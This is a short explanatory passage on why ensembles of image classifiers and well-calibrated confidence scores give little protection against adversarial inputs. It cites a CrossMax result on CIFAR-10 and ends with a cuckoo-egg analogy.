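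Plain deep ensembles are much weaker against adversarial attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways, and under attacks of 6 colour steps, their CrossMax method kept 17 times as much accuracy as ordinary averaging. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, ordinary averaging kept less than 6%. Networks that vary enough to disagree about a foggy photograph can still all be fooled by the same small change.

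Calibration is even easier to defeat, because it describes an average over inputs that were not chosen to cause errors. Suppose an ensemble reports 95% confidence on 1,000 pictures and is right on 950. It is perfectly calibrated, but someone who finds and submits only the other 50 gets a wrong answer every time, at 95% confidence, without altering any pictures. An attacker who can alter them can also push every member of the ensemble towards the same wrong answer, which removes the disagreement that would have given a warning.

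Animals face a similar problem. A small bird may be well calibrated about which eggs are its own, as long as the eggs in its nest are a typical sample. But cuckoos that lay more convincing eggs leave more offspring, so the foreign eggs the bird meets are increasingly ones it would confidently accept.
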